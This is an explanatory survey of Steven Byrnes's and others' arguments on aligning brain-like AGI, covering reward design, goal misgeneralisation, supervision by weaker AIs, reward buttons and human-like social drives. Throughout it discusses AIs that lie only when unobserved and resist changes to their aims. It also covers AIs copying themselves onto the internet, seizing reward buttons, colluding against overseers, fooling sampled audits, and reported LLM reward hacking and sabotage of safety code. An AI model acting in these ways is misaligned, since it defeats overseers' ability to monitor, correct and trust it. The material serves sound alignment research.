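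Programmers could instead train a second network on examples of good and bad behaviour and use its scores as the reward, as companies do with LLMs. Byrnes thinks this works for LLMs only because the companies limit how far the training can move the model from its pretrained state. Without that limit, an LLM finds odd text that the second network happens to score highly, and may end up printing "bean bean bean". This is harmless because the same training makes the LLM less capable. A brain-like AGI would need strong reinforcement learning to become capable, so the same limit would keep it from learning anything useful. Without the limit, he expects a competent agent pursuing a strange goal.

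### Honest when watched

Even a carefully chosen reward may teach the wrong lesson, because programmers can punish only the misbehaviour they notice. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), also by Byrnes, argues that a penalty for lying teaches an AI to avoid being caught lying. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the AI does and what happens in the world, not on what the AI is thinking. Nearly all reward functions in use are behaviorist.

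In the simple case shown in the table, an honest answer scores 0, a successful lie scores 1, and a lie that the programmers detect scores either −10 or −200.

| Answer | Chance of detection | Average reward, penalty 10 | Average reward, penalty 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | | 0 | 0 |
| Crude lie | 90% | −8.9 | −179.9 |
| Careful lie | 1% | +0.89 | −1.01 |
| Very careful lie | 0.1% | +0.99 | +0.80 |

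With the larger penalty, careful lies are no longer worth telling, but very careful ones still are. A learner that can tell the two apart will be honest only when a lie isn't worth the risk. Game-playing programs already learn finer distinctions; MuZero, for example, can learn that touching Pac-Man's ghosts is bad except when they turn blue.

Programmers could set traps by staging opportunities to break the rules and punishing the AI when it takes them. Byrnes compares such an AI to a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will leave, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't stop him wanting to get out. Byrnes recommends traps as a way to check an AI's motives, but not as a way to instil good ones.

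This argument is strongest for a system that is good at judging whether anyone is watching. A less able learner might well learn to be honest, because it would keep misjudging which lies were safe. But the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, and Byrnes has to assume that the AI similarly develops a taste for rule-breaking. He expects this taste to start with small things, such as not mentioning an awkward detail, and to grow each time nobody objects.

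### Aims that generalise wrongly

A learner can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward function, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran to the far end anyway.

A brain-like system could make this sort of mistake because its critic scores a plan before the system carries it out, while its reward function scores only the result. The two scores can differ for anything new. But Byrnes thinks LLM researchers exaggerate the problem because they picture a system that stops learning before release. An agent that kept learning would get no reward for the mistake and would change its habits.

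He makes an exception for actions that later correction can't undo, such as a system copying itself onto the internet, building another AGI or rewriting its own reward function. His other exception is a learner that deliberately avoids an experience because it would change what the learner wants. He himself has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. In *Reward Function Design* he adds that some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect, and so come close to editing their own reward function. Most people approve of that choice, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see it as a learner putting itself beyond correction.

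Preventing one of these failures tends to make the other more likely. As Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, further learning fits a system's desires ever more closely to its reward function, including the errors in it. If the programmers stop the learning early, the system keeps the desires it had at that point, including those based on misunderstandings. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a neat solution.

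### Why tests go out of date

Tests of a brain-like AGI's motives, like tests of its abilities, would go out of date as it continued to learn. Each idea it kept would help it find the next, so its motives could be harmless during testing and dangerous a month later, even if the test had been done correctly.

A system can start to behave badly as it learns more, even if its aim stays the same. Suppose one aims to make people happy. While it knows only about everyday life, it tells jokes and solves people's problems. Once it has learned enough pharmacology, the same aim gives it a reason to drug them. Alignment researchers use "sharp left turn" for a point at which a system's abilities grow far beyond the situations in which its good behaviour was reliable.

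A system that cares about the distant future also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its aims. Byrnes imagines a man who has spent years campaigning for nuclear disarmament and is making progress. Someone offers him a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, and he refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed. An AGI would protect its aims in the same way, whether they were good or bad. Byrnes doesn't think such resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as a sign that they are growing wiser.

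### Supervision by weaker AIs

One popular plan is to have trusted, weaker AIs supervise stronger, untrusted ones. Byrnes thinks this plan lacks a trustworthy supervisor, because even a weak brain-like AGI would have the same problem with its motives. LLMs might be trustworthy enough, but in 2025 he doubted that they were competent enough to make much difference. The mathematical proofs that LLMs produced in 2026 weaken that doubt, at least for work that a computer can check.

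Byrnes also expects supervision to change the supervisor. To judge a system that keeps finding new concepts and options, the supervisor has to learn them too, and if such learning can shift the stronger system's motives, it can shift the supervisor's. An LLM with fixed weights would avoid this risk, but it would have to rely on notes to follow the stronger system's discoveries, which is the kind of task he thinks LLMs do badly.

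Some versions of the plan save effort by checking only a small sample of decisions, perhaps 0.1 per cent. Byrnes objects that a system which has spent six months building a company bases every decision on what it has learned, so a supervisor can't judge one decision without repeating most of the project. The objection overstates the difficulty for some questions, since an auditor who could never run a company can still notice that money is missing. That is much harder if whoever hid the money knows exactly what auditors look for.

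### Whether a learner wants its reward

Alex Turner, who blogs as turntrout, thinks people are too quick to infer an AI's motives from its reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes an AI whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the thoughts that came just before it, which were about rubbish. If the AI wants clean rooms and later discovers what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would make it care about buttons and leave the rubbish lying around. For a similar reason, few people travel across the world to try a drug that would give them enormous reward.

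Turner rejects the reply that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about many other things.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free methods, which, unlike a brain-like AGI, don't plan with a model of the world. Turner expects similar conclusions for many systems that do plan, but thinks this may depend on how much of a system's computation is search done while making a decision. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records gwern's argument that reward really is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

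Byrnes's conclusion survives if Turner is right, because it doesn't require an AI that wants reward for its own sake. Turner's argument changes what the AI would be ruthless about, but an AI that sincerely wanted to write a great scientific paper would also benefit from a secret copy of itself on the internet. The copy could run experiments, hire people and buy computing power.

But the same argument suggests how a system could become decent. If reward strengthens whatever thoughts precede it, a long period of honest and helpful work might build habits of honesty that the system later protects, as a non-smoker protects her dislike of cigarettes. Byrnes would answer that the system also gets reward each time it bends a rule unnoticed, so the habit of bending rules grows too. Which habits take hold first would depend on the training and on how early the system learned to deceive its trainers,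 and neither man has a brain-like learner to test this on.

### Kind people

People learn from reward, and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes considers this good evidence that some reward function produces kindness, so he studies the human one. He guesses that the parts responsible for compassion and for following norms would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code. But they belong to the steering part of the brain, so someone who worked out how the cortex learns could build a powerful system without them.

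Byrnes describes an all-powerful being who offers a person a deal. If she presses a button, her husband gets a small bubble tea and a distant planet with billions of peaceful aliens is destroyed, and nobody will ever know. Nearly everyone would refuse, but an AI would accept if it had learned from thousands of unnoticed violations that such bargains bring reward. Byrnes explains that the person's reward depends on her own thoughts as well as on what others can see. She would suffer a consequence even if nobody found out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant to her.

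The human example is less reassuring because growing up among people is not enough to teach their values. Some of Byrnes's opponents believe an agent with good reasons to cooperate in 95 per cent of situations will come to cooperate in the other 5 per cent. He thinks this is true of most people because of their social drives, and that psychopaths show what happens without them. Psychopaths grow up in ordinary societies and learn the norms well enough to describe them. Psychologists who tried to teach them empathy seem mainly to have taught them to fake it.

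The same example is somewhat reassuring, because appeals to self-interest, particularly the wish to stay out of prison, seem to make some violent psychopaths less dangerous. A callous AGI might likewise behave well for as long as society could punish it. But it would have fewer reasons to cooperate as it grew more capable, and in Byrnes's scenario that growth might take only weeks.

### Why Yudkowsky is gloomier

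Yudkowsky also expects a callous superintelligence, but he thinks the problem is harder to solve than Byrnes does, and they disagree partly about how closely building an AGI will resemble evolution. Evolution selected for having descendants, which gave people drives such as hunger and lust, and those drives then shaped each person's desires over a lifetime. As Byrnes reads him, Yudkowsky expects an AGI's desires to be just as far removed from what its designers intended. Byrnes expects programmers to write the drives directly, which removes the first of these two steps. He thinks the remaining step is still hard, because nobody knows what reward function to write.

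They also seem to disagree about whether a superintelligence can care about anything except how the world ends up. Byrnes is confident that it would have some aims about that, because an AI without them couldn't accomplish much, but he thinks it could have other aims too. He imagines a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and back again. This looks irrational if the customer cares which pizza he gets, but makes sense if he enjoys making the waiter run. In the same way, an AI might lock people up and hand over power later if it wanted them to end up in power, but not if it wanted them to remain in power throughout.

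A commenter objected that Byrnes was misreading Yudkowsky, and Byrnes added a note acknowledging that he might be. The commenter also doubted that such preferences would last. An AI that merely disliked personally committing murder might build a successor without that dislike, much as someone who hates touching insects may pay somebody else to remove them. Byrnes thinks a wish for the world to stay a certain way would carry over to a successor, but is less sure about wishes such as being a good friend.

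Finally, they disagree about how exact the AI's values have to be. Yudkowsky thinks the target is very small, because a superintelligence would determine the whole future according to its values. Byrnes thinks the AI might instead want to give power to some person or institution, or to accept the result of a long period of public deliberation. Some of these outcomes, such as permanent dictatorship, might be terrible, but perhaps humanity would survive. He also doubts that there is a single precise scale for how good a future is.

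### What current models show

Byrnes expects heavier reinforcement learning to make even LLMs less trustworthy. Suppose that after pretraining, 60 per cent of a model's tendencies are reliably nice, 6 per cent are nice only until an opportunity for betrayal comes along, and the rest are rude or incoherent. Training on people's ratings removes the rude and incoherent tendencies, but it can't separate the two nice kinds because they look the same, so one treacherous tendency remains for every ten reliably nice ones. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks then rewards success by any means. If each round doubled the ratio of treacherous to reliably nice tendencies, there would be sixteen treacherous ones for every ten reliably nice ones after four rounds. Byrnes gives no figures and calls his own version oversimplified.

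Reports from 2025 fit the direction of his forecast. Heavy users complained that reasoning models lied and cheated much more than earlier ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI admitted that some of their training exercises had allowed models to succeed by cheating. Turner wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut corners more than any other released model he had used. Byrnes doesn't regard such lies as the failure he fears, because they are obvious and companies know how to train away behaviour they can see.

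An Anthropic experiment gives stronger evidence that reinforcement learning itself can cause wider misbehaviour. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding exercises, then trained it on exercises where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it became more deceptive in unrelated tests and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 per cent of trials. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

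This remedy suggests that the harm came partly from what cheating means in human writing, where people who cheat often also lie. A learner that had never imitated human text might not make that connection, so it might learn to cheat on tests without becoming dishonest elsewhere. For the same reason, telling it that cheating was allowed might not help.

Models have rarely pursued the reward signal itself. In a later essay, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, partly because LLMs already have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking.

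Other recent findings are mixed. Anthropic has published case studies in which leading models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. These show that such behaviour happens, but not how often or why. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, still describes most current LLMs as "pretty well aligned". In a 2026 conversation, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the host is surprised at how capable Claude Code has become while remaining friendly. The two discuss reinforcement learning as a thin layer of goal-seeking on top of imitation, which would explain how a model could be both capable and friendly.

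### What would carry over to a different learner

Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training a model directly on cases like those in a test reduced its misbehaviour in that test but not in separate audits. This lesson probably carries over to a brain-like AGI better than any other, because it depends only on developers rewarding the behaviour they can see. Byrnes predicts a similar result from penalties for lying. Such training can even increase the danger, because it removes a warning sign without fixing the underlying problem.

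Other methods in the study worked much more broadly. The company trained models on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, on stories about AIs that behave admirably, and on conversations in which Claude advises someone facing an ethical dilemma. None of this material resembled the tests, but the models still did better on them. ice-ice-bear (2026), a blogger who summarised the work, notes that one set of this material cut misbehaviour to less than a third.

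*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with documents that discuss the rules a developer has set for a model. Two models that then went through identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which rules the documents had described.

These results are encouraging for LLMs, but they depend on a model taking on the character it reads about. A brain-like AGI that read the same documents would learn what its developers valued without coming to care about it, unless its reward function already gave it a reason to. If Byrnes is right, the most successful alignment methods of 2026 are the least likely to work on the system he describes.

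Greenblatt is more optimistic. He expects training on human ratings, methods for reading a network's internal workings, and precautions that contain an untrustworthy AI to transfer easily to a system like MuZero. The case is stronger for the last two, since neither depends on imitation. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that if current systems behave well because of a tangle of strange drives rather than human-like motives, then alien motives need not rule out safe behaviour. This argument helps against the view that anything alien must be deadly, but less against Byrnes, who expects trouble from a particular training method, however human or alien the result.

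The evidence would count for more if companies combined an LLM with the new algorithm, as Greenblatt expects. A reader of Byrnes's 2026 essay suggested that such a system might pursue long-term goals that were still human-like, because it started from human text. Byrnes thinks the influence of the text would gradually fade. If LLMs in a sealed data centre did go on founding new sciences for thousands of years, he argues, some process would have to determine which ideas they kept, and that process could work indefinitely only if it selected for results.

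One experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* begins to test how fast such an influence fades. According to ice-ice-bear, Anthropic gave versions of a small Claude model different amounts of alignment training, then put them all through further reinforcement learning. The better-aligned versions kept their lead on three measures throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the alignment training. Testing Byrnes's fear would require rewarding the models only for succeeding at long, difficult tasks, until most of their skill came from that reward.

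## How such a system might be given good motives

Byrnes thinks the choice of reward function will influence what a brain-like AGI wants more than anything else its programmers do. In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of his introductory series, he describes two ways to choose one. In "controlled AGI", the programmers decide what the system should want, such as to design a better solar cell without causing a disaster or to do as they ask, and write the reward function to make it want that. In "social-instinct AGI", they give the system drives like those behind human compassion and let it form its own aims from experience, as a child does. Byrnes recommends research on both, because nobody knows whether either would work and a system could combine them.

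### Choosing the aim directly

In Byrnes's account of the brain, the Thought Assessors predict things like a sweet taste or a release of cortisol. The programmers of a controlled AGI would replace these with predictors of things the programmers care about. One might estimate whether a plan helps the user, another whether it deceives anyone, and another whether anyone gets hurt. The programmers could train these predictors by showing the system many videos, with labels marking when a character is honest or in pain. The reward function would then combine the estimates into one number for each plan.

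Adding up a plan's scores for different goals would be dangerous. Suppose one plan scores 100 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −50 for safety, while another scores 5 on each. The first plan wins by 51 to 15, although it would hurt people. Byrnes would set a minimum for each score, or make very high scores count for less and less.

He does not know how to use labelled videos to give a system the right kind of desire. The programmers want a system that hates to deceive people itself. The videos can teach it that Alice does wrong when she deceives Bob, but a system that hates all deception has a reason to take control of people to stop them lying. The programmers could label the system's own actions instead, but they would label only what they noticed, and the system might just learn not to get caught.

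Concepts also have fuzzy edges. For example, it isn't clear whether talking a religious fundamentalist out of believing in a false god helps him. A superintelligence would meet such cases constantly, because it would invent things that no label covered. One that wanted "human flourishing" might find that simulated people fit its concept better than real ones. Byrnes thinks a simple monitor could detect when the predictors disagree or become unsure, but he doesn't know what should happen next. If the system stops whenever it is in doubt, it may never get anything done, and the programmers will then reduce its caution until it does. If it asks people for guidance, it has to rely on its concept of guidance, which also has fuzzy edges.

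Programmers could also try to read the system's thoughts from its network. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes warns against relying on this. A charismatic salesperson may depend on thousands of habits that nobody can describe, and an AGI's world model would have millions of changing entries. A company that paused to examine each change would fall behind one that didn't.

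### The reward button

*Reward button alignment*, also by Byrnes, analyses the crudest version of controlled AGI. A person watches what the system does and presses a button when she is satisfied, which triggers the reward. Byrnes expects the system to want the button pressed as an addict wants a drug, because the press is obvious and comes just before each reward. He doesn't think this would take millions of repetitions, since a person who has had one excellent meal at a restaurant can book another and work out which bus goes there.

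The owner could then offer button presses in return for work. In Byrnes's example, she gives the system $100,000, promises a press if it turns the money into a billion dollars, and spends a year checking for crimes before pressing the button. The check requires only competent lawyers and accountants. The arrangement lasts until the system finds an easier way to get presses, such as brainwashing her or seizing the button. It would then have a reason to get rid of anyone who might take the button away.

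An owner who accepted these risks for a while could offer the system button presses in exchange for a better alignment plan. But the system would try to write a plan that convinced her, and convincing plans can be wrong. Yudkowsky and Christiano have worked on alignment for many years and still disagree about what a good plan looks like. Byrnes also thinks the system would find it easier to escape than to solve alignment. The owner could have two copies of the system debate each plan, but both copies would gain from controlling the button, so they would have a reason to cooperate against her.

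Bostrom suggested a more secure reward in *Superintelligence*. His AI wants secret numbers, which its owners hand over one at a time and can quickly destroy. The first number gives it 99 per cent of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives it 99 per cent of what is left, and so on. Suppose cooperating carries a 1 per cent risk of losing the next number, and rebelling carries a 2 per cent risk of losing everything. Cooperation is then worth at least 98.01 per cent of the maximum (0.99 × 0.99) from the next number alone, while rebellion is worth at most 98 per cent. This advantage can disappear if the AI doubts that its owners will keep their promise. Byrnes thinks the scheme is only slightly better than a button. He also suspects that it would be cruel to get a possibly conscious system addicted and then ration its supply.

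### Drives copied from people

Byrnes is more hopeful about social-instinct AGI, because kind people exist, so some reward function can produce kindness. Programmers would work out which circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem make people care about others, write something similar in code, and leave out drives such as the lust for power.

A good upbringing would not be enough without those drives. Byrnes points to people who have raised wolves or chimpanzees from birth with love and patience, sometimes with gruesome results. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that kindness "is not sneezed into an AI by miraculous contagion from its programmers". A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after its training and could lose its early habits, just as grown children often drop their parents' habits once they live in a distant city. Byrnes thinks its childhood would matter most if it led to early decisions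 that the system couldn't reverse, such as changes to its own code. Bieger and colleagues (2015) disagree in *Safe Baby AGI*. They expect any practical AGI to start in a fairly harmless, baby-like state, and consider a proper education the best hope of making it safe.

### How a circuit could respond to a thought about someone

An innate circuit can't look for the thought "Zoe is sad", because nothing in a person's world model is labeled. Byrnes hypothesizes that the circuit uses the person's own feelings to interpret these unlabeled thoughts. A simplified version has five steps.

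1. Innate detectors respond to faces, human movement, speech sounds and soft touch.
2. A Thought Assessor learns to predict when those detectors will respond. It then also becomes active when the person only thinks about somebody.
3. Other Thought Assessors learn which patterns in the cortex go with the person's own pleasure, distress and excitement.
4. When she thinks that Zoe is happy, some of the patterns for her own happiness become active for a moment, and so does the matching Thought Assessor.
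5. The steering part receives both signals together, one for "a person" and one for "happy", and produces a reward.

The strength of this reward depends on how exciting the person finds thoughts of Zoe, and its sign depends on whether she regards Zoe as a friend or an enemy. The reward also depends on whether Zoe is paying attention to her, so there are four kinds.

| | Zoe's attention is elsewhere | Zoe's attention is on her |
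|---|---|---|
| Zoe is a friend | Sympathy Reward: she enjoys Zoe's happiness | Approval Reward: she enjoys Zoe's good opinion of her |
| Zoe is an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: she enjoys Zoe's suffering | Provocation Reward: she enjoys annoying Zoe |

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes explains that approval is most rewarding when two people are paying attention to each other. He thinks this reward then spreads to situations where nobody is watching. A person can feel proud because she imagines what a friend, Jesus or a cartoon character would think of her. On this account, nobody is born wanting social status itself, because a genome can't specify anything so abstract.

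Experiments support part of this hypothesis. In 2011 Dayu Lin and colleagues stimulated a small region of the hypothalamus in male mice and made them attack females and even an inflated glove. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's group activated a different group of hypothalamic cells in male mice that would normally have attacked pups, and the mice groomed the pups instead. Small innate circuits can control both aggression and care. But neither experiment tested whether a circuit detects another animal's feelings through the observer's own, which is the part a programmer would most need to copy.

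Byrnes complains in *Conclusion*, the last post of his series, that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and practically none on what its reward function is. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he called on AI researchers to fill the same gap in their own field. They already have a few ideas, such as rewarding curiosity or working out a person's goals from her behaviour. Inferring goals this way also has the problem of missing labels, since the learner first has to find the concept "human" in its own world model.

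A commenter on *We need a field of reward function design* objected that no reward function can make a powerful system safe by itself, because the system will go to extremes if it optimises any single number hard enough. In Byrnes's model, people also learn from a single number, and most of them don't go to such extremes, though this may be partly because their power is limited.

### Sympathy, pride and honesty

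*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a scenario in which a group already has a powerful but callous brain-like AGI and asks Byrnes what reward function to write. In this scenario, other groups are probably a few months behind, and at most two years.

Sympathy alone would be a bad motive to give the system, because it could make everyone feel good by drugging them. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval counteracts this in people by making them proud of respecting others' preferences and following norms. He has three main worries about copying both drives into an AGI.

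The system might sympathise with the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would use detectors for human faces and voices to direct its sympathy towards people, and rely on people's concern for animals to protect them. He says people mostly want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice, which would give farm animals little protection.

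The system's good behaviour might also depend on the chance of getting caught. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out, but a superintelligence could make plans with no plausible chance of discovery. However, Byrnes worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, and he will happily annoy people when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest, and that such pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions.

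Finally, sympathy might gradually weaken the system's respect for norms. The system could change a norm against drugging people a little at a time instead of breaking it. Byrnes replies that a system with foresight would notice this and could object. He also reasons that very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would override everything else, so some strength in between should work, though he doesn't know what it is.

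He used to associate kindness with stopping some of a system's learning early, before its desires could fit the reward function too closely. He now thinks that stopping early by itself produces phobias and caution.

To make a system proud of honesty in particular, programmers could have it admire honest people. Byrnes fears that it would mainly learn what pleases those people, including flattery and lies. He prefers to start with what the system enjoys. Someone who loves wine is likely to admire wine experts and then become proud of being one. A system that loved understanding and hated confusion might likewise become proud of finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes explains his own honesty this way, and admits that he may favor the approach partly because it is familiar.

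He would have this "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" study how to protect the world from a hostile superintelligence and discuss the options with people. He calls this his favourite plan but adds, "I hate it and expect it to fail." The AGI's advice could be wrong, or it could be right but so unwelcome that people ignored it. He still prefers this plan to building an AGI that acts on its own conclusions, whose values would have to be almost perfect, or an obedient assistant, which would tell people what they wanted to hear.

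### Cruelty, tribes and copies

Human social drives also produce bullying, feuds and wars. Byrnes's simplest remedy is to make the system regard everybody as a friend, which removes the rewards for hurting and provoking enemies. It could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But if people recognise an emotion by briefly feeling it, a system without spite might misread spiteful people. Byrnes suggests the system may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

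Much cruelty doesn't require spite. People have a reason to stop seeing victims as people, because another person's pain is unpleasant to think about. Someone who wants her friends' approval may also help them persecute outsiders, and an AGI that admired a few chosen people could likewise absorb their prejudices. Removing the enemy setting would not prevent either of these problems.

People also behave well for reasons outside their own heads, such as courts and reputations. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 paper, describes getting self-interested people to act for the good of others as the fundamental alignment problem of human societies. The existence of kind people therefore supports copying human drives less strongly than Byrnes suggests, because a superintelligence might be beyond the reach of the institutions that helped make them kind.

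An AGI might have ten times as many neurons as a person, or a million copies of itself, which no human has ever had. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who as far as he can tell was a good person, with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted racist theories of intelligence. Copying could change how the approval drive works, because people have to get admiration from others, who can refuse, but an AGI could surround itself with copies that admired it. Its sympathy for a million copies might also outweigh its sympathy for a town of people. Byrnes thinks that if his plans worked at all, they would still work after such changes, but he says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

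In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind gave software agents crude versions of guilt and envy, then trained them on games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. An agent's reward was reduced when it earned more than the others (guilt) or less than them (envy). Guilt led agents to do work that the whole group needed but that earned them no reward. Envy led them to punish greedy players, which protected a shared supply of apples, so even an unpleasant drive can help a group cooperate. But the program read the other players' scores directly, so the experiment did not address how a system could work out what somebody else feels.

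Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tested a related idea on LLMs in 2024. They trained models to have more similar internal activity when processing questions about themselves and about others. In a test that gave the models a reason to mislead a would-be thief, the smallest model's rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6 to 17.2 per cent. That model had already learned about people from human text. Nobody has tested either of Byrnes's two paths on a brain-like AGI, because none exists.

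### Raising agents in simulated worlds

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Cannell, who disagreed with Byrnes about hardware, proposes raising small societies of AGIs in sealed simulations and choosing the designs whose agents learn what others value and help them get it. The agents would know only their simulated world, which would be at the level of an early civilisation, so they would have little knowledge to help them work out that they were being tested. Cannell compares alignment to powered flight, which many people doubted until the Wright brothers demonstrated it in public.

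In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes strongly favours tests before release but worries that the same code might produce a kind AGI in a simulation and a dangerous one in the real world. Cannell accepts that simulations can't guarantee safety. The simulations would be most informative if some agents had overwhelming power over others, because a society of equals shows little about how a superintelligence would treat people.

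The cost of training a society of a hundred agents depends on how much computing power each agent needs, which is disputed. At Byrnes's estimate of $13,000 per training run, the society would cost $1.3 million, and researchers could try many designs. At Greenblatt's estimate of $200 million per early system, it would cost $20 billion.

### Doing the work in time

In a sudden takeoff, researchers would have to choose a reward function before anyone finds the algorithm. A brain-like AGI could think faster than they do, but they would have to trust it before asking it to solve its own alignment. Byrnes therefore wants people to solve most of the problem and leave the AGI only narrower questions, such as how future inventions might distort its motives.

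Commenters on Byrnes's July essay debated whether an untrustworthy AGI might do the research for pay. One proposed training it to avoid risk, so that it would prefer a small certain payment to a gamble on ruling the universe. The philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have developed this idea. Byrnes replied to the commenter with an example in which the AGI has three choices.

- It can rebel, with an even chance of ruling the universe or ending up with nothing.
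- It can give flattering advice and collect $500, but the advice fails and another group's AI later destroys it.
- It can give honest advice, which brings it $500 and safety with probability *X*, and nothing if people don't believe it.

However cautious the AGI is, honesty can't beat rebellion unless *X* is more than 50 per cent, because ruling the universe is at least as good for the AGI as $500 and safety. Greater caution also makes the certain $500 for flattery more attractive. The commenter thought honest work would almost certainly succeed, so the disagreement was mainly about how hard it is to protect the world.

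LLMs are better placed to help because they already exist. If Byrnes is right that they will stall before superintelligence, researchers may have years to use them. LLMs could search the literature on the hypothalamus, write simulations of candidate drives and run thousands of small experiments. Byrnes plans to compare research on personality with his theory of drives, to learn how different innate settings produce adults who seek the truth or tell others what they want to hear. An LLM could read far more of that research than he can.

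But no program can check whether a reward function will keep a superintelligence kind, the way Lean can check a proof. A toy agent might behave well only because it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. LLMs are therefore likely to speed up the experiments more than the work of judging which results will carry over to a superintelligence. They may also speed up the search for the algorithm itself.

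Few people are doing this work. A tally that Byrnes cites puts worldwide spending on AGI safety at about $150 million a year up to 2024. He guesses that well under 1 per cent of that, or less than $1.5 million a year, went to technical alignment research unrelated to LLMs. The Astera Institute's new AGI programme has about $100 million a year. A few million dollars would greatly increase funding for the alignment research, but the field would still need researchers who understand both neuroscience and reinforcement learning.

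### Whether safety research speeds up the algorithm

Byrnes thinks safety researchers can study what the brain rewards without studying how it learns. A scientist studying learning in rats needs only something they like, such as cheese, and something they dislike, such as an electric shock, and doesn't need to know the rest of their reward function. He rates possible research projects out of five stars, giving five to working out human social drives and minus five to working out the brain's learning algorithms in detail.

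He gives only three stars to checking his own account of the brain, partly because some of that work would come close to revealing the learning algorithm. A complete map of the connections in a human brain could, with a great deal of interpretation, supply the model of human emotions that his plan lacks, but it would raise the same problem by showing how the cortex is wired. Some drives, such as curiosity, may also be necessary for intelligence, so a group that had the learning algorithm but a poor reward function might find the missing drive in a safety paper.

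Byrnes says that most people trying to reverse-engineer the cortex are committed to publishing their ideas and code promptly. Publishing work on social drives would probably add little to what they would find anyway, whereas withholding it would leave whoever succeeds without safety ideas to use. This argument doesn't justify publishing a safety researcher's own ideas about the cortex.

He also asks readers who share his worries not to start their own brain-like AGI project in the belief that they would be more careful than everyone else. He says that many of the groups now trying to build AGI began that way, including OpenAI and his own employer, Astera.
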